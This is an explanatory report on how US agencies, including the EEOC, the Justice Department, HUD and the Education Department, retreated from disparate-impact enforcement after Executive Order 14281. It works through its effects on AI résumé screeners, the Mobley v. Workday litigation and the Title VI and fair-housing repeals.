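# How US federal agencies withdrew from disparate-impact enforcement after Executive Order 14281

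## What is disparate-impact liability, and what did the 2025 order tell agencies to do?

Under disparate-impact liability, US civil rights law holds an employer, lender, landlord or recipient of federal money responsible for a neutral practice that has unequal and unjustified effects on a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop using this theory as far as the law allows. Four agencies took most of the actions that followed: the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which polices hiring; the Department of Justice; the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD); and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lending.

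Ending enforcement, repealing a rule and ending disparate-impact liability are different events. A rule stays in place when an agency stops enforcing it, and a statute may still impose liability after the agency repeals the rule. Liability ends only when nobody, including private plaintiffs, can win a case over unequal effects. No agency can end liability that Congress wrote into a statute.

### Effects without intent

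Disparate treatment, the more familiar kind of discrimination, means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. An employer who throws out applications from women has done this. A lawsuit over disparate treatment depends on the employer's motive, while a disparate-impact claim depends on how a practice affects people, whatever the motive.

The Supreme Court established disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Black workers at one of the company's generating plants challenged its requirement that people have a high school diploma or pass intelligence tests to be hired into or transferred to certain jobs. Duke Power had not designed either requirement to measure whether a person could learn the work. The company had once openly segregated its workforce, and the trial court thought it enough that this had stopped, according to the North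 Carolina History Project's *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The appeals court ruled for the company because it found no discriminatory intent behind the tests.

The Supreme Court ruled for the workers anyway, holding that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers "practices that are fair in form but discriminatory in operation". Under the Court's business necessity test, a requirement that excludes Black applicants must be related to job performance. The Court also limited its ruling, saying that Congress had not guaranteed anyone a job regardless of qualifications and had outlawed preferences for any group, minority or majority.

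Spiropoulos points out in *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action* that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 did not expressly provide for disparate-impact claims. The U.S. Supreme Court had read them into Title VII, the part of the Act on employment, so it could also adjust the rules for them. It did so in 1989 in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a case about Alaskan salmon canneries. The Court held that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification. The workers then had to persuade the judge that the justification failed.

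### The test that Congress wrote in 1991

Congress answered with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which put disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time. The wording, which appears in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, sets out three steps:

1. The plaintiff demonstrates that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
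2. The employer loses unless it demonstrates that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Congress defined "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion, which undid the *Wards Cove* rule on who has to convince the court. For the third step, Congress restored the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. Business necessity is a defense only to a disparate-impact claim, so an employer cannot use it to justify intentional discrimination.

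### A résumé screener, worked through

Suppose 800 men and 400 women apply to an employer that uses an AI tool to sort résumés. The tool advances 480 of the men, or 60%, and 180 of the women, or 45%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

The EEOC and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 to explain how employers should test and validate their hiring methods. Under the section on measuring disparities, the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Four-fifths of 60% is 48%, or 192 women. The tool advanced 12 fewer women than that, so its selection rate fell below the threshold.

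A flag under the four-fifths rule is not enough to establish liability. The rule is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. Here the numbers are large enough that, if the tool were equally likely to advance men and women, a gap this wide would occur by chance about once in a million tries. If the tool had advanced 24 of 40 men and 9 of 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but a gap that size would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

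So the plaintiff probably clears the first step, and the argument moves to why women advance at a lower rate. Suppose the tool lowers applicants' scores for breaks in their work history, which more of the women have. The employer might show from its own records that people with unbroken histories do the job better. The plaintiff might reply with a version of the tool that ignores the breaks, predicts performance just as well, and advances 54% of women. If the employer refuses to adopt that version, it can lose at the third step. It cannot simply lower the pass mark for women, because Title VII separately forbids different cut-off scores by sex or race.

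The guidelines also contain an early example of the difference between enforcement and liability. If later interviews offset the screener's effect, so that the hiring process as a whole showed no adverse impact, the agencies would usually choose not to act against the screener. A rejected applicant could still sue, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced overall result is no defence when one stage of the process unlawfully screens people out.

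The effects test matters more for software than it did for diplomas. A disparate-treatment case needs evidence of motive, such as an email, a remark, or an excuse that proves false under questioning. When a scoring model screens applicants, there may be no such evidence. Its vendor may have trained it on past hires without giving it a field for sex, and the recruiter may see only a number. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) warns that even the employer may be unable to say why the tool rejected a good candidate. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, is arguing for disparate-impact liability, but this point does not depend on her politics. When nobody can explain a rejection, the pattern of results is often the only evidence an outsider can get.

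Under Title VII, a plaintiff must normally identify the particular practice that causes the disparate impact. If she can show that the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. Congress wrote this provision long before anyone used machine learning to hire, but it fits that use rather well.

### Four laws, four foundations

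Employment is the area where the theory has its firmest footing. The table shows where it stood elsewhere when Trump signed the order.

| Law | Field | Lead federal agency | Basis of the effects standard in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII, Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Employment | EEOC | Supreme Court reading (1971), then statute (1991) |
| Title VI of the same Act | Federally funded programmes | Justice Department coordinates; each funding agency enforces | Regulation |
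| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Sale, rental and financing of homes | HUD | Supreme Court reading (2015), with a HUD regulation on how to prove a case |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) | Lending | CFPB | Regulation B, which called it the "effects test" |

The last column largely decides how much an agency can undo by itself.

### What the order contains

Trump begins the order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), by describing disparate-impact liability as a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" that arises from any difference in outcomes between groups. He argues that it "all but requires" businesses to consider race and engage in racial balancing, therefore violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and keeps employers from using genuine job-related tests.

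The first of these claims overstates the law. Under Title VII, a plaintiff who shows a difference in outcomes must also tie it to a practice, and may still lose if the employer shows that the practice is a business necessity. Title VII also states that no employer has to give any group preferential treatment because of an imbalance in its workforce.

The worry about racial balancing has more support. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had outscored minority candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. Firefighters who had done well on the exam sued for disparate treatment and won. The threat of liability had led the city to discriminate, roughly as Trump's argument predicts.

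Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had considered the same danger in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Writing for four Supreme Court justices on this point, she answered that high standards of proof would keep employers from resorting to quotas. Her answer is somewhat weaker now, because one of the safeguards was a light burden on the employer, and Congress made that burden heavier in 1991. Employers can get caught between the two kinds of claim, but the Court in *Ricci* did not decide whether this makes the statute unconstitutional.

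Section 2 of the order makes it US policy to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) likewise described the order as "eliminating the use of disparate-impact liability in various contexts". Section 4 uses milder wording, under which all agencies "shall deprioritize enforcement" of statutes and regulations to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability. It lists the central section of Title VII and the Justice Department's Title VI regulations among them.

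Section 3 goes further for Title VI, the law on federally funded programmes. Title VI regulations need the president's approval to take effect, and Trump revoked parts of two approvals, from 1966 and 1973, including approval of the words "or effect" in a rule about where grant recipients locate their facilities. Revoking an approval does not delete anything from the Code of Federal Regulations, so section 5 also directs the attorney general to start repealing or amending every agency's Title VI regulations.

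The order then set three deadlines. Within 30 days, by 23 May 2025, the attorney general had to give the president a list of all federal regulations, guidance and orders that impose disparate-impact liability, with steps for removing them, and a list of other laws and decisions that impose it, including state ones. Within 45 days, by 7 June, the attorney general and the chair of the EEOC had to assess every pending investigation, lawsuit and legal position that relied on disparate impact. HUD, the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other agencies that enforce fair-lending, housing or consumer-protection law had to assess their own pending proceedings by the same date. Within 90 days, by 22 July, all agencies had to review existing consent judgments and permanent injunctions. Because these are court orders, an agency that wants to be released from one generally has to ask a judge.

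In each case, the order told the agencies to take "appropriate action" in line with the new policy, which left them broad discretion. The EEOC later closed workers' pending disparate-impact charges. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the FTC also gave up such cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and push companies into decisions based on race.

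Under Section 7, the attorney general must determine whether federal law preempts (overrides) state laws that impose disparate-impact liability, or whether those laws have constitutional defects that "warrant Federal action". The attorney general and the EEOC must also advise employers on promoting access to jobs for people without a college education. This instruction fits poorly with the rest of the order, because needless education requirements were the complaint in *Griggs*.

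Under the order's closing provisions, which are standard for executive orders, agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

### What a president can change alone

Enforcement priorities are the easiest thing to change, because agencies never have the staff to pursue every violation and have to choose their cases. Section 4 of the order relies on that discretion, and a later president could reverse it just as quickly.

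Guidance, meaning an agency's published view of what the law requires, is nearly as easy to withdraw. An unusually large share of what the EEOC issues is guidance, because Title VII lets it issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, as the EEOC (2026) acknowledged in its regulatory plan. Most of the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, are therefore the agency's interpretation, even though they appear in the Code of Federal Regulations like any other rule. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the EEOC split its plan to rescind them for this reason. The agency put the interpretive parts straight at the final-rule stage without inviting public comment, but it had to issue a proposal first for the recordkeeping duties.

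Binding regulations take longer to rescind because an agency generally has to use the same notice-and-comment process as for adopting them, as the law firm Jackson Lewis notes. The agency publishes a proposal, which it may later change or drop, takes comments and issues a final rule with an effective date. The effect of a repeal depends on how far the statute itself supports disparate-impact claims. Title VI offered little support without the regulations, because the Supreme Court had already barred private suits to enforce its disparate-impact rules in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). The Fair Housing Act offered much more, because the Court had held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Act itself allows such claims. For lending, where the CFPB has since removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B, it is more open to argument whether the statute alone supports them.

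The executive branch cannot change Title VII's three steps, which only Congress can amend and only the courts can strike down or narrow in a way that binds employers and workers. Trump's statement that the theory is unconstitutional and a June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel guide the executive branch, but neither binds a judge. Title VII allows three parties to bring these claims: the EEOC, the attorney general, or "a person who may bring an action". That person can still sue when the EEOC and the attorney general do not. According to the National Law Review, withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines would remove the agency's roadmap for validating a hiring test but leave the underlying liability unchanged.

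A woman rejected by the résumé screener could therefore still sue under the 1991 test, but without a federal investigator, who could have demanded the records of all 1,200 applicants before anyone filed a lawsuit. On her own, she would know only that she did not get an interview, and she could not easily find out that the pass rates were 60% and 45%.

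## How did the EEOC stop pursuing disparate impact, and what does that change for AI hiring tools?

On 15 September 2025, the EEOC's leaders told field offices in an internal memo to close every pending charge based solely on disparate impact. The instruction covered charges under Title VII and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects workers aged 40 and over. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), staff had until 30 September to close the charges and until 31 October to send right-to-sue letters. A worker has 90 days from receiving the letter to file in federal court.

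Few charges were exempt from closure. According to the National Law Review's *Final Impact?* (2025), staff could keep a charge open if they could reach a finding of no reasonable cause (a finding against the worker) by 31 October. Jim Paretti of the law firm Littler says any other exception needed approval from the agency's leadership. Staff also had to stop conciliation, the settlement talks that the agency normally brokers between worker and employer, for charges based only on disparate impact.

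Mixed charges, which allege both disparate impact and disparate treatment, stayed open, but staff could pursue only the disparate-treatment part. That would do little for the woman whom the résumé screener turned down, because an investigator would look for proof that somebody meant to exclude women, and such proof may not exist.

### What a worker loses

Workers can still sue, but without the EEOC's resources or subpoena power, as the Associated Press noted in a story carried in 2LT International News' *Critics warn EEOC retreat weakens protections against algorithmic bias* (2025). In cases about hiring algorithms, the subpoena power matters more than the resources, because without it an applicant generally gets the employer's records and the tool's settings only after her complaint survives a motion to dismiss. To get that far, she has to make a plausible case for a disparity she cannot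 see.

A single applicant's disparate-impact case is also hard to finance, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. An applicant who wins on disparate impact can get back pay, a court order and legal fees.

Jackson Lewis' *EEOC to Halt Investigations into Disparate Impact Claims* says the policy could backfire on employers, because workers can skip the agency's process and sue. That is plausible for workers who already have a lawyer and some data.

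Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, tried to get the investigations reopened. She says that Amazon's quotas left drivers no time to use a bathroom, which was harder on women, and that the company fired her for missing the quotas. The EEOC closed her charge on 29 September 2025, and she sued the agency three weeks later. According to Public Justice's *Cross V EEOC* (2025), her lawyers argued that the EEOC has no power to exclude a whole category of charges, because Congress wrote that it "shall" investigate and conciliate them. They also argued that the agency had in effect made a rule without public comment or a quorum of three commissioners.

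Judge Trevor McFadden dismissed the case on 25 November 2025 without deciding any of this. He held that Cross lacked standing, meaning she had not shown the kind of injury a court can remedy. *The EEOC Can Chart Its Own Path*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, traces his reasoning to a 2023 Supreme Court decision that federal courts are not the place to demand more enforcement from the executive. McFadden pointed out that Cross could sue Amazon directly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*, last updated in July 2026, shows no appeal.

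Cross had also asked the judge to extend the filing deadline for everyone whose charge the EEOC had closed, and to make the agency tell them about the lawsuit. The judge granted neither request, so for letters sent by 31 October, the deadline to sue passed around the end of January 2026. In June 2026 another federal judge adopted the reasoning in *Cross* in dismissing a challenge to the EEOC's handling of transgender workers' cases, according to HR Dive. Neither judge held that the closures were lawful, but if other courts follow them, it is hard to see how any worker could get a ruling on that question.

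### The constitutional argument

The memo relied on the president's power to set priorities. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, sought stronger grounds by asking the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel for an opinion on whether the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII are constitutional as the EEOC had been applying them. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June, concluded that the provisions are unconstitutional when applied that way.

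The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race on purpose, but it allows laws that merely have unequal effects. The office argues that a law against unequal effects can still be unconstitutional because it leads employers to make decisions by race. Nearly every job qualification has an unequal effect on some group, so an employer that wants to avoid lawsuits will watch its racial numbers and adjust its decisions to improve them. New Haven did this in *Ricci* when it threw out the firefighters' exam. The office reasons that since Congress could not order employers to make decisions by race, it cannot pressure them into it either.

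*Ricci* supports only part of this. The office concedes in a footnote that New Haven lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit, and argues that this shows how strong the pressure is. But the Court also offered a remedy for that pressure, ruling that an employer may not take race-based action without such evidence. Only Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for himself, questioned whether the statute is constitutional.

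The office next turns to *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court case about voting. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act to prohibit certain discriminatory results, and courts had read the amendment broadly for decades. In *Callais* the Court limited liability to circumstances that give rise to "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". The office wants to limit Title VII liability in the same way, with unequal effects used to detect hidden intent. To do this, it makes three changes to the test that Congress wrote in 1991.

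**Business necessity becomes easy to show.** The office reads "necessity" to mean convenient or helpful, and presumes that background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are job-related. Only a practice with no plausible connection to the job could create liability. The employer with the résumé screener would therefore not need records showing that people with unbroken work histories perform better. It would probably be enough to say that steady employment suggests reliability.

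**Causation becomes strict.** The applicant would have to show that the tool's penalty for career breaks, and not other differences between the applicants, produced the gap between 60% and 45%. She would also have to allege supporting facts in her complaint, which is difficult because she does not know the penalty exists. The office has a good basis for the principle, because Congress required a "particular employment practice" that causes the disparity. The exception for processes whose parts nobody can separate might help her, if a court applied it to a scoring model.

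**The alternative must be equally effective.** Even if she learns of the version that ignores breaks and advances 54% of women, she must prove that it would serve the employer just as well, counting cost and other burdens. She loses if the point is reasonably debatable, and a vendor could make it so by citing the cost of retraining or a slight loss of accuracy. The office takes the language about cost from *Wards Cove*, although Congress told courts to use the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. The office can partly defend this because the passage repeats Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Watson* from a year earlier, but only four justices supported that part of the opinion.

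### What the critics reply

*Griggs* is a problem for the whole theory because the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent and the workers still won. The office replies that there was at least a serious risk that Duke Power intended to discriminate, and notes that the company introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but the Court's stated reason for its ruling was that Congress cared about the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

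The 1991 Act is even harder to reconcile with the view that disparate impact is just a way to prove intent. Congress made employers prove business necessity, and it limited damages to intentional discrimination, expressly excluding practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact. It would have had no reason to make that distinction if it saw disparate impact as just a way to prove intent.

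The National Women's Law Center, in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"*, likewise relies on *Griggs* and the 1991 Act, and adds that *Callais* is not relevant because it concerned voting and a different constitutional amendment. This last argument is weaker than the others, because judges who worry about race-based decisions can read any statute narrowly to avoid them. The Supreme Court has just done so with a law that Congress had amended to cover results. Title VII is better protected by its detailed text, in which Congress spelled out who has to prove what.

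The Justice Department told businesses in a press release that they can use tests and background checks related to job performance without fear of violating Title VII simply because the outcomes differ between groups. The National Women's Law Center warns that employers who follow the opinion do so at their own risk, and cites a March 2026 ruling in which a federal court in California rejected the same office's reading of a different statute. The Center is right about the risk, because a judge who hears a worker's case now will start from the 1991 text and the precedents on it.

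The office left age claims out of its opinion because the Constitution does not treat age as it treats race. Its argument therefore does not support the EEOC's decision to close age charges as well.

### Withdrawing the guidance

The EEOC has meanwhile been taking apart the guidance and data collection that supported disparate-impact enforcement. In July 2026 it moved to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of private employers report their workforce demographics each year in EEO-1 reports, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). These reports count employees, not applicants, so they couldn't reveal a screener's pass rates, but they could show an investigator which employers deserved a closer look.

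In October the commissioners voted to withdraw 2012 guidance on how employers should treat applicants with criminal histories, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The vote was two to one. Automated background checks make it easy to exclude everyone with a record, and such blanket rules are a typical target for disparate-impact claims. Duane Morris cautions in *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* that the legal risk remains, partly because many states and cities have their own laws on such screening.

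The Uniform Guidelines are the largest piece of guidance that the EEOC moved to rescind. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 items, all labeled essential in the Guidelines, that an employer must cover to document that a test predicts job performance. The office called this an unlawful burden. The EEOC then sent its rescission to the White House for review, and it was at that stage in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Review comes before publication, so the Guidelines were still in force then.

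Even a final rescission by the EEOC would not by itself withdraw the Guidelines at the other agencies that adopted them. The EEOC issued them in 1978 jointly with the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission, since replaced by the Office of Personnel Management. The Justice Department is unlikely to keep applying rules that its own lawyers have called unconstitutional.

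### Testing an AI hiring tool after the retreat

The EEOC withdrew its advice on AI first. In 2023 it had published technical assistance on how to check hiring software for adverse impact, and warned employers that they might be responsible for a tool even if a vendor had designed it. The agency later cited this document in support of a job applicant suing the software company Workday. By May 2025 the agency had deleted the document, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

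Employers now have some reason to doubt whether they should keep testing their tools. The Office of Legal Counsel considers it intentional discrimination to change a neutral practice in order to alter the racial balance, so an audit that leads to a change could become evidence against the employer that ordered it. But an employer that runs no audit cannot tell how well it would do in a private lawsuit. Even on the office's lenient reading, an employer can be liable for refusing an equally good tool with a smaller disparity, and it is unlikely to know about such a tool without looking for one.

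Two law firms that advise employers favor testing. Maatman and colleagues recommend regular audits, and Jackson Lewis recommends keeping records of disparate-impact analyses and of the evidence that a practice is job-related. *Ricci* offers some support for this advice, because the Court said that an employer may consider, before it uses a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. Testing a screener before using it is probably safer than discarding its results afterwards.

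*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models for bias by having them score about 361,000 résumés in which the applicants' apparent race and sex were randomised. Among applicants with similar qualifications, the models gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. The paper estimates that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. Newer models may behave differently.

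The four-fifths rule would miss a gap that small. If a tool advances 50% of one group and 47% of another, the ratio is 0.94, well above the rule's 0.8 threshold. An analyst would need the records of roughly 2,100 applicants in each group before a three-point gap was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A large employer has those records and a federal investigator might, but a rejected applicant has only her own.

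### Mobley v. Workday

One way around this is for many applicants to sue together. The main test of that approach is Derek Mobley's case against Workday, in which the EEOC once took his side. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some rejections, including his, allegedly came within hours. The court threw out the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case now depends on disparate impact.

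Workday first argued that it could not be liable because it was not the applicants' employer. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, the court let the claims proceed because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software. This may matter more to vendors than anything the EEOC has done since, because if the theory holds up, applicants can sue the company that built the tool instead of pursuing hundreds of employers one at a time.

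The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin preliminarily allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action, a group lawsuit that people have to opt into. In the order reproduced in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, she reasoned that the question of whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for all of them. More than 15,000 people have joined. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday make an early appeal of her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

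On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex and disability as well as age. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three features at issue, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that recruiters make the decisions. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not record it.

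Workday also compares the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison proves little, because most applicants would get rejection or silence with or without a biased tool. By the plaintiffs' account of a Workday witness's testimony, employers received more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. A useful comparison would be between the rejection rates of older and younger applicants, with the features on and off, and would require data on applicants' ages.

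Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each of the 15,000 will have to proceed individually.

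## Why did repealing the rules matter more for federal funding than for housing?

For federally funded programmes, the disparate-impact test came only from regulations that agencies had issued under Title VI. Once the Justice Department deleted its regulation in December 2025, it could no longer hold the organisations it funds responsible under Title VI for unequal effects. HUD proposed a similar repeal for housing a month later, but the Supreme Court had already held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, so renters and home buyers could still sue if HUD went ahead.

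### What the Justice Department deleted

Title VI forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. The Justice Department's old regulation also barred its grant recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration" that had a discriminatory effect. The Department of Justice (2025) deleted the paragraph containing that ban on 10 December 2025, along with the words "or effect" in a paragraph about where recipients locate their facilities. It also deleted its provisions on affirmative action, and one on recipients' employment practices when the grant's main purpose is not to provide jobs.

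The department mainly argues that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that an agency carrying out a statute cannot prohibit more than Congress did. It also repeats the order's constitutional objection about racial balancing and argues that the old rules were costly and confusing. It says each reason alone would justify the repeal, so a challenger would probably have to defeat all of them.

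Under the new rule, the department expects recipients to have racial data on the people they serve, and it may still cite unequal outcomes to help prove intentional discrimination. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program objects that claims of intentional discrimination may not work against a policy that officials adopted with good motives, even if its unequal effects stem from past discrimination.

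### Why nobody else could enforce the rule

Private plaintiffs could not take over enforcement from the department because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Martha Sandoval sued over the effect of Alabama's English-only driving test on people born in other countries. The state agency that ran the test received money from the Justice and Transportation Departments, so it had to follow Title VI regulations. The Court ruled 5–4 against Sandoval, holding that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI for intentional discrimination, but that Congress gave them no right to enforce regulations that go further than the statute.

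In *Sandoval*, the Court assumed without deciding that the disparate-impact regulations were valid, but said they were in "considerable tension" with its earlier cases. The Justice Department now relies heavily on that remark. The remark does help the department, but five justices had taken the view in *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1983) that agencies could issue such regulations.

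After *Sandoval* in 2001, only the agency that supplied the money could enforce the disparate-impact regulations, by investigating a recipient and, as a last resort, cutting off its funds. The Justice Department describes its own enforcement since then as "minimal and sporadic". For fiscal years 2020 to 2024, it counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews of all kinds, although it makes more than 5,000 awards a year. The repeal therefore probably ended few cases. It may matter more to recipients that checked their own practices because the grant terms required it, and now have less reason to.

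### Repeal without public comment

The rule took effect on the day the department published it. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts" from the usual notice and comment. The department reasons that its rule is exempt because Title VI sets conditions on grants.

Willett, in *Department of Justice Issues Rule Eliminating Disparate-Impact Liability From Title VI*, calls the missing comment period notable for a change with such sweeping effects. The Harvard program notes that the Justice Department had tried something similar in January 2021, at the end of Trump's first term. The wording of the exemption from public comment fits grant conditions fairly well, and the department cites four earlier rules that relied on it, the oldest from 1981. But when federal agencies last rewrote their Title VI regulations together, in 1973,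 the Justice Department and HUD both reviewed public comments first, although this past practice does not necessarily reflect a legal requirement.

No one appears to have challenged the Justice Department's rule in court so far, perhaps partly because a plaintiff has little to gain. A plaintiff who won on procedural grounds would restore a regulation that only the department can enforce, and the department has said it will not pursue disparate-impact liability against recipients of its funds.

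### The other departments

The Justice Department coordinates Title VI across the government and must approve other agencies' regulations under it. It said it expected them to consider similar changes. The Department of Commerce (2026) removed its disparate-impact provisions in April 2026, and the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior have done the same. The Department of Transportation (2026) followed on 11 June, giving much the same reasons, and its change took effect immediately. Its old regulation covered the siting of facilities, so a transit agency could have had to justify putting most of its bus depots in Black neighbourhoods. Now the department would have to show that the agency chose the sites in order to discriminate.

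The Education Department's repeal, which took effect on 24 July, has been more contentious because the department had used the effects standard to investigate school discipline. *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Black students are more likely than others to be suspended or expelled. The department says that under Democratic administrations its investigators found schools guilty "solely because data indicated the school disciplined more minority students". Under the effects standard, a gap in outcomes is not supposed to be enough on its own. Some investigators may have relied on the gap alone, but the department named no cases in its announcement.

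Sixty civil rights and education groups condemned the Department of Education's repeal, which the department also issued without public comment. In *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) wrote that the repeal would likely face a legal challenge. On the same day, the Department of Health and Human Services removed its own provisions, again without notice and comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

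Each department's repeal covers only the money that department gives out. A city with grants from two departments has to meet the stricter conditions, so it can still be subject to a disparate-impact rule after one department has repealed its own.

### Why housing is different

The Supreme Court ruled in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act covers policies with unequal effects as well as intentional discrimination. A Dallas nonprofit had argued that Texas kept the city segregated by awarding too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the opinion for a majority of five.

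He relied partly on the Act's text, which makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. He read that wording as being about results. He also relied on Congress's 1988 amendments to the Act. By then, nine federal appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims. Congress left those rulings alone and added some exemptions, including one for landlords who turn away people convicted of making or dealing drugs. It would hardly have needed that exemption if landlords were liable only for intentional discrimination.

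Kennedy also set limits, partly to answer the worry about racial balancing. A plaintiff cannot win with a statistical gap alone and has to show that a particular policy caused it. A landlord or developer must also be allowed to explain the valid interest that a policy serves. When the case went back to the trial court, the nonprofit lost under these limits.

HUD cannot undo that decision; only Congress or the Supreme Court can. The Court may be more likely to do so now, because three of the five justices in the majority have left. The Office of Legal Counsel's constitutional argument about hiring would also apply to housing with little change.

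### HUD's fourth attempt

HUD has rewritten or tried to rewrite its disparate-impact regulation under every president since Barack Obama. According to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee, the 2013 version covered any practice that "actually or predictably results in a disparate impact" on a protected group or that perpetuates segregation. The regulation has a three-step test much like the one in Title VII.

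In 2020, the first Trump administration replaced HUD's 2013 disparate-impact standard with a rule that made cases harder to bring. The new rule included a defence, under certain conditions, for practices meant to predict an outcome, which would have helped companies that sell scores predicting how likely a tenant is to pay. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 standard in 2023.

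On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete the regulation without replacing it. HUD says that courts should decide how disparate-impact theory applies, but does not claim that such suits are invalid, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) points out. HUD's best argument comes from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Judges may now ignore HUD's test, so it gives landlords less certainty than it used to.

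The Justice Department cited the same decision to justify repealing its Title VI rules, arguing that a statute has a single best meaning and that the Supreme Court has already found it. That argument supports the effects standard when applied to housing.

Some of HUD's other reasons are weaker. HUD says its rules presume discrimination whenever outcomes differ, but the 2013 standard lets a defendant win by justifying the practice. HUD also says the repeal is part of its effort to cut regulatory burdens, but elsewhere in the proposal it says the repeal brings "no change in burden" for those whose practices are challenged.

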